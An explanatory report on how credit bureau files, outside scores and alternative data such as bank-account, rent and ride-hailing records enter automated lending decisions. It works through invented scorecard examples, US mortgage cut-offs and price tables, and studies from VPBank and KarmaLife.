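# Credit scores and third-party data in lending: how they enter automated decisions and how applicants can contest them

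## What are credit scores, and who supplies outside data to lenders?

A credit score is a number that ranks people by their estimated chance of failing to repay a loan. Lenders use it to decide whether to lend and on what terms. The score is based on a person's credit file, which is held by a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing and sells reports on them. Lenders also buy other data about applicants, such as how they have managed their bank accounts, whether they pay their rent and, in some markets, how they drive. The main laws in this field are the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 in the United States, and the General Data Protection Regulation in the European Union.

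US credit bureaus, which are older than credit scores, began in the late 1800s as lists of people who had not paid their debts to local merchants, according to *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012), an industry survey by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. By the early 1970s there were more than 2,250 bureaus, most of them local or regional. Computer databases and nationwide credit cards then favoured larger bureaus, and the three largest today are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Large lenders adopted credit scoring in the 1970s, and the bureaus began selling scores in the late 1980s. In 2011, US lenders opened 113 million credit cards, car loans, mortgages and other consumer loans, and used bureau data in the vast majority of those approvals.

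### One application and the organisations behind it

A ride-hailing driver who applies for a used-car loan at a dealership fills in a form with a name, address, job and income. The driver usually does not know which credit bureau the lender buys data from or which score it orders.

The lender knows what is on the application form and how the applicant has handled any earlier loans from that lender. It buys other information from a credit bureau, paying one fee for the credit report, which is the copy of the applicant's file that the bureau sells, and another for a score. The lender picks the scoring model and sets the cut-off, the score below which it refuses an application or sends it for manual review.

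Most of the bureau's information about the driver comes from other organisations. The CFPB found that in 2012 each of the three big bureaus held files on more than 200 million adults and received monthly updates on over 1.3 billion accounts. Bureaus sell reports to lenders, landlords, insurers and employers. Lenders can buy a score with the report, but employers get a version without one. Bureaus also sell lists of promising customers to firms that want to send credit offers, and they sell credit monitoring to the people they hold files on.

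Bureaus get these records from lenders, debt collectors and other organizations, known as furnishers. Most furnishers of credit records are lenders that also buy reports, so the driver's bank may supply records on its own customers and buy records on other lenders' customers. A furnisher knows its own accounts in detail but little beyond them. The big bureaus had about 10,000 furnishers in 2012, but the ten largest furnishers supplied more than half of all accounts on file.

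Reporting borrowers' payment data to credit bureaus, known as furnishing, is voluntary in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer and Credit Reporting, Scoring, and Related Policy Issues* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, lists its costs as including registration fees, security requirements and the risk of legal costs. Furnishers benefit indirectly, because they help maintain a pool of data that they also use, and because borrowers pay more promptly when they know that a late payment will appear on their credit reports. Lenders also have a reason to withhold data, because a bureau may sell a list of a lender's best customers to its competitors.

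The last organisation in the chain is the score developer. The best known are FICO, whose models produced most of the ready-made scores that US lenders bought in 2012, and VantageScore, which the three big bureaus set up as a joint venture in 2006. A developer keeps its formula secret and sells the use of it, and the bureau delivers the resulting score with the credit report. This is an outside score, meaning one that a company other than the lender makes and the lender uses as an input to its decision. Many lenders also produce scores with their own models, but these use variables from the credit report, so much of the data still comes from outside.

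This division of labour matters when something goes wrong. If the driver's card issuer reports a late payment that never happened, or the bureau puts the debt of someone with the same name in the driver's file, the score will be misleading even if the formula is flawless. Correcting the file helps only with errors of this kind. If the file is right but someone applies the formula wrongly, the error is in the score. Even if the data and the arithmetic are both right, the driver may still think the result unfair, for example because one bad year outweighs ten good ones.

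### What a credit file contains

The core of a file is a list of accounts. For each one, the bureau normally records the type of credit, the limit or original amount, the balance, the dates on which the account opened and closed, and whether payments arrived on time. Around this core, according to the CFPB's *List of Consumer Reporting Companies* (2025), the three big US bureaus keep:

- names, addresses, date of birth and, where a lender has reported it, employment history;
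- debts in the hands of debt collectors, including overdue phone and cable bills, and medical debts of more than $500 that are over a year old;
- some public records, such as bankruptcies;
- inquiries, which show who has asked for the report.

A "hard" inquiry follows an application for credit, and other lenders can see it. A "soft" inquiry, such as an existing lender's routine review, does not affect scores and appears only in the copy of the file that the person orders, so that copy differs slightly from the one a lender sees.

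In 2012, the public records in credit files also included civil court judgments and tax liens (government claims on a person's property for unpaid tax). The bureaus removed all the civil judgments and almost half of the tax liens after stricter standards for matching such records to people took effect in July 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A credit file omits much that a lender would like to know, including the borrower's income, assets and purchases, and the interest rates and fees on existing debts. A report can show that a borrower owes $9,000 on a car and has never missed a payment, but not whether the interest rate is 4% or 24%, or whether the borrower earns enough to take on a second loan. Regular rent and electricity payments are not reliably included either, though a debt collector may well report the same bills if they go unpaid.

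### Several files and many scores

The driver probably has three files, one at each big bureau, and they are likely to differ. Some smaller banks and many debt collectors do not report to all three bureaus. Some furnishers report every payment, while others report only late ones. The bureaus may also record the same information differently. For example, one may enter an overdue debt and its penalties as two items, while another enters them as a single sum.

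Andrew Davidson & Co., a mortgage risk analysis firm, measured how much these differences change a score. According to *Dropping tri-merge reports hikes mortgage risk, paper claims*, an article in the trade newspaper American Banker, the firm calculated VantageScore 4.0 for 245 million people from each bureau's data. Because the scoring model was the same each time, any gaps between a person's three scores came from differences in the files. For 35% of people, at least one score was 10 or more points from their middle score. For 18% the gap was at least 20 points, and for 7% it was at least 40.

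The bureaus' trade association, which publicised that study, has an interest in the result because it wants mortgage lenders to keep buying three reports per applicant, while the Mortgage Bankers Association wants them to buy one. The other side's figures are similar. Smith (2026), who heads the bureaus' association, cites a rival analysis of about 105,000 applications, which found that two-thirds of borrowers would stay in the same price band if the lender used a single report. The two sides disagree less about the size of the differences than about how much it matters that roughly a third of borrowers would move to another band.

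A single credit file yields many scores because there are many scoring models. FICO alone had 49 in 2012. Models differ in what they predict, the type of loan they serve and how recent they are. The most common scores estimate the chance that someone will fall 90 days behind on a new loan within two years. The FHFA's *Credit Scores* lists three competing versions that the housing regulator has approved for US mortgages, though lenders can so far use only two of them.

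*Methodology Update* (Haughwout, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how credit scores change when the model changes but the data does not. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York replaced one score with another in a large panel of Equifax files, with both scores running from 300 to 850. Half of the borrowers' scores changed by 20 points or more. The ranking was much more stable than the individual scores, and about 85% of people who scored below 620 on the old model also scored below 620 on the new one. The new model also scored some 33 million people whom the old one could not, and most of them received low scores.

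So the driver has no single credit score. A person who buys a score from a bureau will probably not get the one the lender buys, as the CFPB's *The impact of differences between consumer and creditor purchased credit scores* warns. The lender may use another model or another bureau, the file may have changed in the meantime, and some scores sold to consumers are purely educational and not used by any lender.

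### Outside data beyond the credit file

Because the standard file leaves so much out, a second market has grown to supply lenders with other data. The table shows the main kinds of data that US lenders can buy, with some of the sellers on the CFPB's 2025 list. The CFPB compiled the list from the companies' own descriptions and did not verify them.

| Kind of data | What it contains | Some sellers |
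|---|---|---|
| Bank-account data | Applications for accounts, openings, closures and the reasons for them | Chex Systems, Early Warning Services |
| Rent and household bills | Payments of rent, utilities and phone plans | Experian RentBureau, MicroBilt |
| Public records | Property ownership, liens, court judgments, bankruptcies, professional licences | LexisNexis Risk Solutions |
| Income and employment | Jobs and pay | The Work Number, Pinwheel |
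| High-cost loans | Payday loans, rent-to-own deals and other credit to riskier borrowers | Clarity Services, DataX, FactorTrust, Teletrack |

Many of these sellers belong to the big bureaus. Experian owns Clarity Services, TransUnion owns FactorTrust, and Equifax owns DataX, Teletrack and The Work Number. These sellers' files are still separate from the three standard credit reports, so someone who checks only those reports will miss them. For example, the bureaus removed court judgments from their files after 2017, but LexisNexis Risk Solutions still sells them to financial institutions.

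Lenders can also buy data showing that someone has applied for a bank account or a high-cost loan, according to *Beyond the Score* (Watterson, 2024), a market report sponsored by LexisNexis.

Some data reaches lenders only with the applicant's permission. Experian's *How Expanded FCRA Data Is Revolutionizing the Credit Universe* (2022) describes Boost, a service that lets people add their phone, utility and streaming payments to their Experian credit file. These additions do not help an applicant whose lender buys data from Equifax.

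### Vehicle history and driving data

Car loans also involve vehicle history, which describes the car and is easy to confuse with data on driving. Experian's *Measuring the Impact of Vehicle History on Automotive Lending Risk* lists the records the company sells, which cover accidents, odometer readings, changes of owner and title problems. Experian also condenses them into a score for the vehicle. It permits lenders to use this data to judge the car as collateral (property the lender can take if the borrower stops paying) but never to judge the borrower, so a lender may approve the borrower but reject the car.

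Driving data describes a person at the wheel, or at work. It comes in three kinds, from different sources.

An *official driving record* is a licensing authority's record of a person's licence, violations and suspensions. Private companies resell this information. Insurance Information Exchange sells motor vehicle records, and Drivers History, a TransUnion subsidiary, sells data on driving violations that it gathers from government agencies and public sources.

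*Telematics data* is driving data sent by a car or phone, such as speed, braking and location. Arity, which the insurer Allstate owns, reports trips, miles, night driving, hard braking and phone use while driving, and computes a driving score from them. The score does not measure how someone repays debts. It can also be unclear whom telematics data describes. Connected Analytic Services, a Toyota affiliate, stores data by vehicle and releases a report after verifying who owns the car, but other people may drive it too.

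A *platform work record* is a ride-hailing company's data on a driver's trips, hours, earnings and ratings. Unlike official driving records and telematics data, it includes information on income, but it may show very little about how safely someone drives. The CFPB's list has no category for platform work records. The CFPB says that insurers and employers buy the other two kinds of data, and does not mention lenders.

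### Scores that inform a decision and scores that settle it

In the dealership example, the lender now has the applicant's form, credit report and score, and perhaps some of this other data. It can use the score in two different ways.

When a loan officer reviews an application, the credit score is one piece of evidence that the officer weighs with everything else. The officer may notice that an applicant's only late payments date from a few months in hospital, ask for bank statements, and lend despite a low score.

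In the other, software compares the score with the cut-off and issues the answer. The CFPB noted in 2012 that bureaus can deliver reports and scores the instant a lender asks for them, which makes instant credit possible at car dealers and in department stores. A score of 619 against a cut-off of 620 can mean refusal, and nobody looks at the hospital months. The lender chose the cut-off, so neither the bureau nor the developer has refused the loan, but once the lender has set it, the outside score determines the outcome.

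Many arrangements fall between fully automated and fully human decisions. A lender can let software approve applicants with high scores and refuse those with low scores, leaving only the middle to its staff. It can also name a staff member as the decision-maker on every refusal, while its staff follow the score each time. A person then formally makes the decision, but the software would have given the applicant the same answer.

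## How does an outside score become a loan decision?

A scorecard is the classic tool for turning a credit file into a number. It lists the points to add or subtract for each feature of the file, and the total is the score. A lender can compare the score with a cut-off, use it to look up the loan's price in a table, or feed it into its own model. How much a false record harms the applicant depends on which of these the lender does, as a small invented scorecard can show.

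### Building a scorecard

Developers start with old loans whose outcomes they know. They label each borrower a repayer or a defaulter by a fixed rule, such as whether the borrower fell more than 90 days behind within two years, and look for features of the credit file that differ between the two groups. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the usual next steps. Developers may split the borrowers into segments, each with its own scorecard. They sort each feature's values into a few ranges, or bins, give every bin a number, and fit a logistic regression to those numbers. They usually aren't allowed to use race or gender as features.

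The number for a bin is its weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln(share of all repayers in the bin ÷ share of all defaulters in the bin)

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that a value of zero means average risk for the sample. Bins with a higher proportion of repayers than the whole sample get positive values, and bins with a higher proportion of defaulters get negative ones.

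Suppose a developer has 31,000 old loans. Borrowers repaid 30,000 of them and defaulted on 1,000, so the odds of repaying were 30 to 1. One feature is whether the file shows a late payment in the past two years.

| Late payments in the past two years | Repayers | Defaulters | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27,000 (90%) | 600 (60%) | ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 0.41 |
| One or more | 3,000 (10%) | 400 (40%) | ln(0.1 ÷ 0.4) = −1.39 |

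Borrowers without a late payment repaid at odds of 45 to 1, six times the odds of 7.5 to 1 for borrowers with one. Developers use information value to measure how well a feature separates repayers from defaulters. For each bin, they subtract its share of all defaulters from its share of all repayers and multiply the difference by the bin's weight of evidence. They then add up the results, which here gives an information value of about 0.54.

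The regression combines the features:

ln(odds of repaying) = c + w₁ × WoE₁ + w₂ × WoE₂ + …

WoE is the weight of evidence of the borrower's bin on each feature. Software picks the constant c and the weights w that best fit the old outcomes. If late payments were unrelated to the rest of the file, their weight would be about 1. But people who pay late also tend to have card balances close to the limit, and the scorecard already takes points off for that, so the weight is lower. If it is 0.87, a late payment divides the odds by about 4.8 instead of 6. Because the formula is a plain sum, anyone who has it can see what each feature contributed, which regulators require of scorecards, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026).

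Logarithms of odds are awkward to read, so the developer converts them to points:

score = A + B × ln(odds of repaying)

Developers choose A and B, typically by deciding how many points should double the odds, as *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) describes. If 600 points means odds of 30 to 1 and every 20 points doubles the odds, then B is 20 ÷ ln 2, or about 28.9, and A is 600 − B × ln 30, or about 501.9. The points for a bin are B times the feature's weight times the bin's weight of evidence, which gives plus 10 for a clean payment record and minus 35 for a late payment.

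### One false late payment

Take the ride-hailing driver at the car dealership, and suppose the lender buys this invented score.

| Feature | The driver's file | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 600 |
| Late payments in the past two years | None | +10 |
| Card balances | Under 30% of the limits | +15 |
| Oldest account | More than ten years old | +15 |
| **Score** | | **640** |

On a scale where the odds of repayment are 30 to 1 at a score of 600 and double every 20 points, a score of 640 means odds of 120 to 1. That is one default in 121 loans, or about 0.8%.

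Now the driver's card issuer reports a late payment that never happened. The scoring model correctly applies its rules to this false record, moving the driver from the "none" bin to the "one or more" bin and subtracting 45 points. The score is now 595, which means odds of about 25 to 1, or a 3.8% chance of default. If the lender's cut-off is 620, it refuses a loan it would have approved without the false record.

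A lender can have reason to refuse an applicant who, even on the false record, has a 96% chance of repaying, because one default wipes out the profit on many good loans. A lender that earns $200 when a borrower repays and loses $12,000 when a borrower defaults needs 60 repayers per defaulter to break even. On this scale, odds of 60 to 1 correspond to a score of exactly 620.

The same false record would have changed the decision only for applicants whose true scores lie between 620 and 664. An applicant with a true score of 670 would have dropped to 625 and still got the loan, and one with a true score of 600 would have failed anyway.

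### Cut-offs in practice

The best-documented cut-offs are for US mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy most conventional mortgages from lenders, so their score requirements effectively become the industry's, according to the website The Mortgage Reports. Fannie Mae's *B3-5.1-01, General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) generally requires a score of at least 620 for fixed-rate loans and 640 for adjustable-rate loans when a person assesses the loan by hand. Exceptions include loans where no borrower has a score.

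Most borrowers have three scores, one from each big bureau. Under the rule in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative Partner Playbook* (2026), each borrower's score is the middle of the three, or the lower if there are only two, and the score used for the loan is the lowest among its borrowers. The rule gives some protection against errors. If the false late payment is in only one of the driver's files, the three scores might be 640, 640 and 595, and the middle one is still 640. If the card issuer reports it to all three bureaus, the middle score falls too. A couple who apply together get less protection, because the lower of their two middle scores counts for both.

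Fannie Mae no longer has a minimum score of 620 for loans that go through Desktop Underwriter, its automated system. The system analyses the credit report directly, and Fannie Mae says that scores are "not an integral part" of its risk assessment. The false late payment can still hurt the driver's application because it is in that report.

### Price tables

Even where the score plays no part in Fannie Mae's approval, it affects the price of the loan. When Fannie Mae buys a mortgage, it charges the lender a one-off fee that depends on the score and on the loan's size relative to the home's value. Lenders generally pass this fee on to borrowers. The next table, from Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026), dated 9 September, gives the fees for loans with terms of more than 15 years that cover more than 75% and up to 80% of the home's value.

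| Classic FICO score | VantageScore 4.0 | Fee, as a share of the loan |
|---|---|---|
| 780 or more | 800 or more | 0.375% |
| 760–779 | 780–799 | 0.625% |
| 740–759 | 760–779 | 0.875% |
| 720–739 | 740–759 | 1.250% |
| 700–719 | 720–739 | 1.375% |
| 680–699 | 700–719 | 1.750% |
| 660–679 | 680–699 | 1.875% |
| 640–659 | 660–679 | 2.250% |
| 639 or less | 659 or less | 2.750% |

Suppose the driver wants to borrow $300,000 for a home and the invented scores are Classic FICO scores. The fee is $6,750 at a score of 640 and $8,250 at 595. The false late payment therefore costs the driver $1,500, which is painful but much better than a refusal.

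Score errors can also harm more borrowers under a price table than under a cut-off. A borrower whose score drops from 800 to 755 is still well above a cut-off of 620, but the fee on the same loan rises from $1,125 to $2,625. Small errors can matter too, because the table has many steps. A borrower who drops from 640 to 639 pays the same fee as one at 595. Fannie Mae waives the fees for first-time buyers with incomes up to the area median, or up to 120% of it in expensive areas.

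### A model inside a model

Many lenders have models of their own and treat the outside score as one feature among several. Write s for the outside score and x for something else the lender knows, such as income. A simple version of the lender's model is:

ln(odds of repaying) = a + b × s + c × x

The outside score is itself the output of a model, which we can call f, so the full calculation is:

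ln(odds of repaying) = a + b × f(credit file) + c × x

The lender chose a, b and c and can inspect them, but it has no access to f, which belongs to the score developer. A driving score could enter a lender's model in the same way.

Suppose b is 0.02 and, at a score of 640, the lender's model gives the driver odds of 80 to 1, a default risk of 1.2%. The false late payment takes 45 points off s, so the logarithm of the odds falls by 0.9 and the odds fall to about 33 to 1. The estimated risk is now 3.0%. If the lender refuses anyone above 2%, it refuses the driver again, this time using a model with no "late payment" feature. The lender's staff can establish that the outside score made the difference, but they cannot tell from their own model which record lowered it.

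Because f is nested inside the lender's model, the lender's estimates change when the developer replaces f with a new version, even if the lender changes nothing. In the New York Fed's comparison of two models, half of the scores changed by at least 20 points. With b at 0.02, a 20-point change multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.5. A careful lender would therefore refit its model before switching scores.

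### How much lenders' models depend on outside scores

Lenders seldom publish their models, but researchers can use two loan datasets that include outside scores. FICO released one for a machine-learning competition in 2018. It holds 10,459 applications for home-equity credit lines (loans secured on the applicant's home), with 23 features each, according to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024). The task is to predict who fell more than 90 days behind within two years. One feature, "ExternalRiskEstimate", is an outside score that *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) describes as a black-box metric from external agencies.

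*Text Serialization and Their Relationship with the Conventional Paradigms* (2024) gives importance scores for the features in this data. The outside score gets 391, months since the last credit inquiry gets 103, and months since the last missed payment gets 33, on a scale with no natural unit.

*Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) notes that the other 22 features also come from credit bureau data. A model built without the outside score could get some of the same information from them, so a high importance value does not show how much accuracy the outside score adds.

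That overlap can hurt the driver. *FasterRisk* (2022) includes a small points model for the FICO data in which higher totals mean higher risk. An applicant gets two risk points if the outside score is 78 or less and two more if it is 70 or less (this score uses a different scale from the driver's). The applicant also gets two points if 85% or less of the accounts in the file have always been paid on time. A single false late payment can therefore count twice, once through the outside score and again through the share of accounts always paid on time.

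The other public dataset comes from Home Credit, an international consumer lender, and contains three outside scores. *Interpretable Credit Default Prediction with Ensemble Learning and SHAP* (2025) used SHAP, a method that measures how much each feature contributes to a prediction, and found all three scores among the most important features. Higher outside scores lowered the predicted risk, but each additional point made less difference among people with medium and high scores. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Credit Risk Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025) also found that outside scores had the most influence in each of the three models it compared, ahead of the size of the loan relative to the price of the goods.

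Outside scores are much less useful in some markets. *Enhancing default prediction in alternative lending* studied loans to people whom traditional banks serve poorly. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen repayer as safer than a randomly chosen defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Gini coefficient, another common measure, is 2 × AUC − 1. Credit scores alone gave an AUC of only 0.6, or a Gini coefficient of 20%. A model that also used loan details and a selection from more than 300 credit bureau variables reached 0.854, or about 71%. Some of the gain came from a more flexible type of model, but most of the extra data came from the same bureaus that supply the scores. The credit files evidently held a lot of information about these borrowers that the standard score did not capture.

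### New scores for US mortgages

The US mortgage market is moving to newer credit scores. For nearly 30 years, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted only Classic FICO, a family of older FICO models. A 2018 law, the Credit Score Competition Act, required their regulator, the FHFA, to set up a process for approving other scores, and in 2022 the FHFA approved VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T.

| Model | Data it uses | Status in early December 2026 |
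|---|---|---|
| Classic FICO | A snapshot of the credit file, without rent | Accepted; due to retire in September 2028 |
| VantageScore 4.0 | Trended data, and rent where the file contains it | Accepted from all approved lenders |
| FICO 10T | Trended data, and rent where the file contains it | Pilot planned for December 2027, limited use for April 2028, broad use for September 2028 |

The dates for FICO 10T are targets that may change, according to *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Liezel Once, 2026). *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026) reports the retirement of Classic FICO. The Federal Housing Administration has a faster schedule for the mortgages it insures and will accept both new models from January 2027.

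VantageScore 4.0 became available to a limited group of lenders in April 2026, and Fannie Mae opened it to all of its lenders on 9 September (*VantageScore® 4.0 Broad Lender Availability*, 2026). That month, 37% of conventional applications in Desktop Underwriter included a VantageScore, according to Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative*. Finished loans lag behind applications, and VantageScore reported that its share of newly securitised mortgages was 5% in September and more than 20% in October (Rodriguez, 2026, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*).

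#### Trended data and rent

Trended data records how a borrower's balances and payments have changed over time. For example, two people might each owe $3,000 on a credit card with a $10,000 limit. A year ago one of them owed $9,000 and has been paying it down, while the other owed $500 and has been borrowing more each month. Their current balances are identical, but a model with trended data can treat the first as the safer borrower.

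Rent matters most for people with few loans. FHFA director William Pulte said in the agency's announcement, *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026), that the change would help millions of people who pay their rent responsibly qualify for mortgages. However, the new models can only use rent that is in the credit file, so years of on-time payments don't help a tenant whose landlord doesn't report them.

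Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac note that Desktop Underwriter, Fannie Mae's automated system, and its Freddie Mac counterpart already used trended data and rent before the new scores arrived. So for a loan that goes through Desktop Underwriter, the choice of score mainly affects the price.

#### Why one person gets different scores

Part of the difference comes from the data, as with the two cardholders. VantageScore 4.0 can also score people whose credit histories are too short for Classic FICO. Even with the same data, two developers will choose different bins and fit different weights. A lender's executive told the trade publication Once about borrowers with a FICO score of, say, 642 and a VantageScore of 708. A loan originator interviewed in the same publication described the opposite pattern, saying that people with long credit files, like her own, tend to score lower on VantageScore 4.0.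 These are impressions from people in the business, so we can't use them to estimate how common either pattern is.

The scales can also differ. A and B in the scorecard formula can be set freely, so 700 on one model may not mean the same odds as 700 on another. Fannie Mae's September price table allowed for this by setting every VantageScore row 20 points above the matching FICO row. But Sinnock (2026) reports in *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had unified their prices for the two models by the end of the month, and Rodriguez confirms that both now use one grid.

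The choice of model therefore affects how much a borrower pays. Under the September table, the borrower with scores of 642 and 708 would have paid a fee of 2.25% with Classic FICO and 1.75% with VantageScore, a saving of $1,500 on a $300,000 loan. If the shared grid keeps the Classic FICO rows, the VantageScore fee drops to 1.375% and the saving rises to $2,625. If the old 20-point allowance reflected a real difference between the scales, some of that saving comes from the choice of scale rather than the borrower's risk.

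The lender chooses the scoring model for each loan. It must use the same model for every borrower on the loan, and FHFA says Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac will not, for now, accept scores from more than one model on the same loan. But a lender can obtain both scores through the companies' underwriting systems and submit the better one. A borrower whose lender checks only Classic FICO may never learn that a cheaper loan was available.

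The FHFA, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac say the new models predict default better than Classic FICO. Lenders can now test this, because the two companies have released historical scores. *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac release FICO 10T credit score data* (Nunes, 2026) reports that the July 2026 release covers loans they acquired between about 2013 and 2025. Lenders can use the data to check how well the new scores rank people who got a mortgage. But because all of those loans passed the older rules, the data can't show how the people whom Classic FICO helped keep out would have repaid.

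### What bank-account data adds

The new mortgage scores still depend on the credit file, which lacks the income and everyday spending shown in bank-account records. *The Use of Cash Flow Data in Automated Credit Underwriting* (2019) provides the most detailed US evidence on whether these records improve predictions. Courchane and Baines, economists at the consultancy Charles River Associates, wrote the study for FinRegLab, a research organisation.

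FinRegLab recruited six lenders that already used bank-account data in highly automated decisions. Four lent mainly to consumers and two to small businesses. Some combined the data with credit bureau records, others used it without those records, and at least one used it to give applicants a second chance. The lenders did not share their formulas, but they provided individual measures from the accounts and, in some cases, the scores they calculated from them. Most also provided traditional credit scores and the repayment record of each loan.

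The economists had loan-level data from five of the six lenders, and analysed each lender separately because the products and data were too different to pool. They checked whether the bank-account measures differed between defaulters and repayers, fitted logistic models of default, and calculated the AUC. They also repeated the tests within racial, ethnic and gender groups, which they inferred from borrowers' names and addresses.

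Bank-account data predicted default at all five lenders, including among borrowers with very low credit scores or none. It often distinguished good risks from bad among people with similar traditional credit data, which is the best evidence that it contains information the credit file lacks. It also predicted default about equally well within each demographic group, so it was not merely a proxy for race or gender. Using the data raised scores for likely repayers and lowered them for likely defaulters.

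These findings may not apply to other lenders. All six lenders had already invested in bank-account data and believed in it, and their customers were not typical of the US population. Most had started using the data during the long economic expansion after 2009, so the study provides little evidence of how the models would perform in a recession. As with the mortgage data, nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

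A smaller study from Malaysia, *AI-BAAM* (2025), tested bank statements from small businesses. The best single feature was the growth rate of the average account balance, with an information value of 0.484, compared with 0.213 for years in business, the best feature from the application form. A logistic regression on both kinds of data reached an AUC of 0.850, while two more complex machine-learning methods reached 0.720 and 0.730. The study had only 366 cases, which puts complex methods at a disadvantage, and the exact figures could easily change with more data.

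For the driver, bank-account data could soften the effect of the false late payment. Suppose the account shows steady earnings, and the lender's refitted model gives the outside score half its former weight, so that b is 0.01 instead of 0.02. If the driver's odds again start at 80 to 1, losing 45 points now lowers them to about 51 to 1. That is a default risk of 1.9%, just inside the lender's 2% limit, so the driver gets the loan even though the error is still in the file.

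## When do lenders use driving records?

Some lenders in Asia, Africa and Latin America decide on loans to ride-hailing drivers using the ride-hailing company's records of trips, fares and ratings, which give a fuller picture of a driver's work than bank statements do. This is the best-documented use of driving data in lending, although these records mostly measure work and income, not safe driving. There is much less evidence on lenders' use of telematics data and official driving records. One company that finances cars uses telematics to spot borrowers who may stop paying, but there is no good public evidence that lenders refuse people over speeding tickets or hard braking.

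### VPBank's models in Vietnam

The most detailed account comes from VPBank, a Vietnamese bank that works with Be Group, the country's second-largest ride-hailing company. Be Group's customers take more than a million rides a week, according to *Case study* (Kolechko, 2024). Dmytro Kolechko is VPBank's chief risk officer, so he is describing his own bank's product. *Case study of using Ride hailing to improve decision making* (Kolechko, 2023) presents three models, only one of which scores drivers. The other two score passengers who want a credit card or an unsecured personal loan.

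For each customer, the bank took six months of bookings and sorted the trips by time, fare, place and frequency. It noted, for example, whether a trip fell between 11pm and 5am, whether it began at an airport, and whether the passenger paid in cash. It calculated about 1,400 features from these records, using totals, averages and percentages for single months and longer periods. The bank also had application details and credit histories. Kolechko rated each feature by its information value, counting 0.3 or more as strong.

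| Feature group | Examples | Features tested | Strong features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal and account details | Class of driving licence, type of phone, time since registration | 85 | 11 |
| Trips | Total fares, airport trips, driver's wallet balance relative to income | 1,229 | 21 |
| Use of the app's services | Customer rating, total payments, share paid in cash | 96 | 2 |
| Credit history | Recent inquiries, outstanding loans, past arrears | 42 | 24 |

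None of Kolechko's examples measures speed, braking or crashes. The closest to an official driving record is licence class, and drivers with higher classes had lower default rates. Drivers with large wallet balances relative to their income were also better risks, but that ratio is a sign of savings rather than driving.

The bank compared three algorithms. Logistic regression combined the features using their weights of evidence, as in the scorecard above. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The recurrent neural network processed a customer's most recent trips in order, using the fare, distance, date, hour, weekday, and types of pick-up and drop-off point. If a customer had too few trips, the bank padded the sequence.

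The next table gives the Gini coefficients. The figures in brackets are the population stability index (PSI), which measures how much the distribution of scores differs between two groups of customers, usually the original sample and a later one. PSI uses the same formula as information value, with the two groups in place of repayers and defaulters. Lenders commonly treat a PSI below 10% as a small difference.

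| Borrowers | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting | Recurrent neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 48.7% (5.9%) | 49.7% (8.1%) | 50.7% (9.6%) |
| Passengers: credit card | 57.3% (1.7%) | 58.5% (5.0%) | 59.7% (6.3%) |
| Passengers: personal loan | 42.3% (3.9%) | 43.1% (7.8%) | 44.1% (9.3%) |

The neural network was the most accurate for all three groups, but VPBank deployed logistic regression. For drivers, the network's Gini coefficient was two points higher, so it would correctly rank about one more pair in every hundred pairs of a repayer and a defaulter. But the network was less stable and hard to explain. The choice also partly reflected the bank's software, because logistic regression was easier to install in its loan system. Kolechko wrote that VPBank would need a more robust engine to run advanced algorithms.

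Kolechko also claims that ride-hailing data predicts repayment better than traditional data, though less well than data from phone companies. He gives no Gini coefficient for either comparison, so readers have only the bank's word for the claim. His reasons for ranking phone data higher are plausible (people stay with a phone company for longer and use it more often), but they are not measurements. By his count, more than half of the credit history features were strong, against fewer than 2% of the trip features, which suggests that traditional data predicts better. This is not conclusive, because a model can combine hundreds of weak features and many of the trip features are variations on one another.

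The results are still useful evidence that trips predict repayment. Kolechko says the neural network used only trip data and reached 50.7% for drivers. But he does not report how many borrowers the test covered or how the bank defined default, so outsiders can't judge how precise that figure is.

Grab, a larger ride-hailing company in Southeast Asia, also lends to its drivers. According to Kolechko, the head of Grab's payments business said in a speech that driving style could play a part in those loans. Other descriptions of Grab's lending focus on work and finances. FICO, which supplied technology for it, mentions ride patterns and payment habits, and the research firm Ipsos describes loans based on platform earnings instead of conventional credit scores.

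### Do platform records beat credit files?

A study from India makes the direct comparison that VPBank's study lacks. KarmaLife, a start-up that lends to gig workers, ran a pilot with CGAP, a financial inclusion organisation housed at the World Bank. *Putting Gig Data to Work*, by Anand and Murthy, described the pilot while it was still under way. KarmaLife used rides, earnings and other work data to offer loans of one to six months. Most borrowers had short credit files or none, and they repaid 90% of the loans on time.

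That repayment rate does not show how well the data predicted repayment. With the worker's consent, KarmaLife takes repayments directly from the platform's payouts, before the worker can spend the money. A lender with this arrangement could expect fewer missed payments even if it chose its borrowers badly.

In *Leveraging Transactional Data for Micro and Small Enterprise (MSE) Lending*, Caire and Fernandez Vidal (2024) studied 15,000 KarmaLife loans to drivers for Porter, a truck and motorbike delivery platform. They fitted ordinary logistic scorecards instead of using the company's own model. Credit bureau data alone gave an AUC of 0.67 (a Gini coefficient of 34%), platform data alone gave 0.66 (32%), and the two together gave 0.71 (42%).

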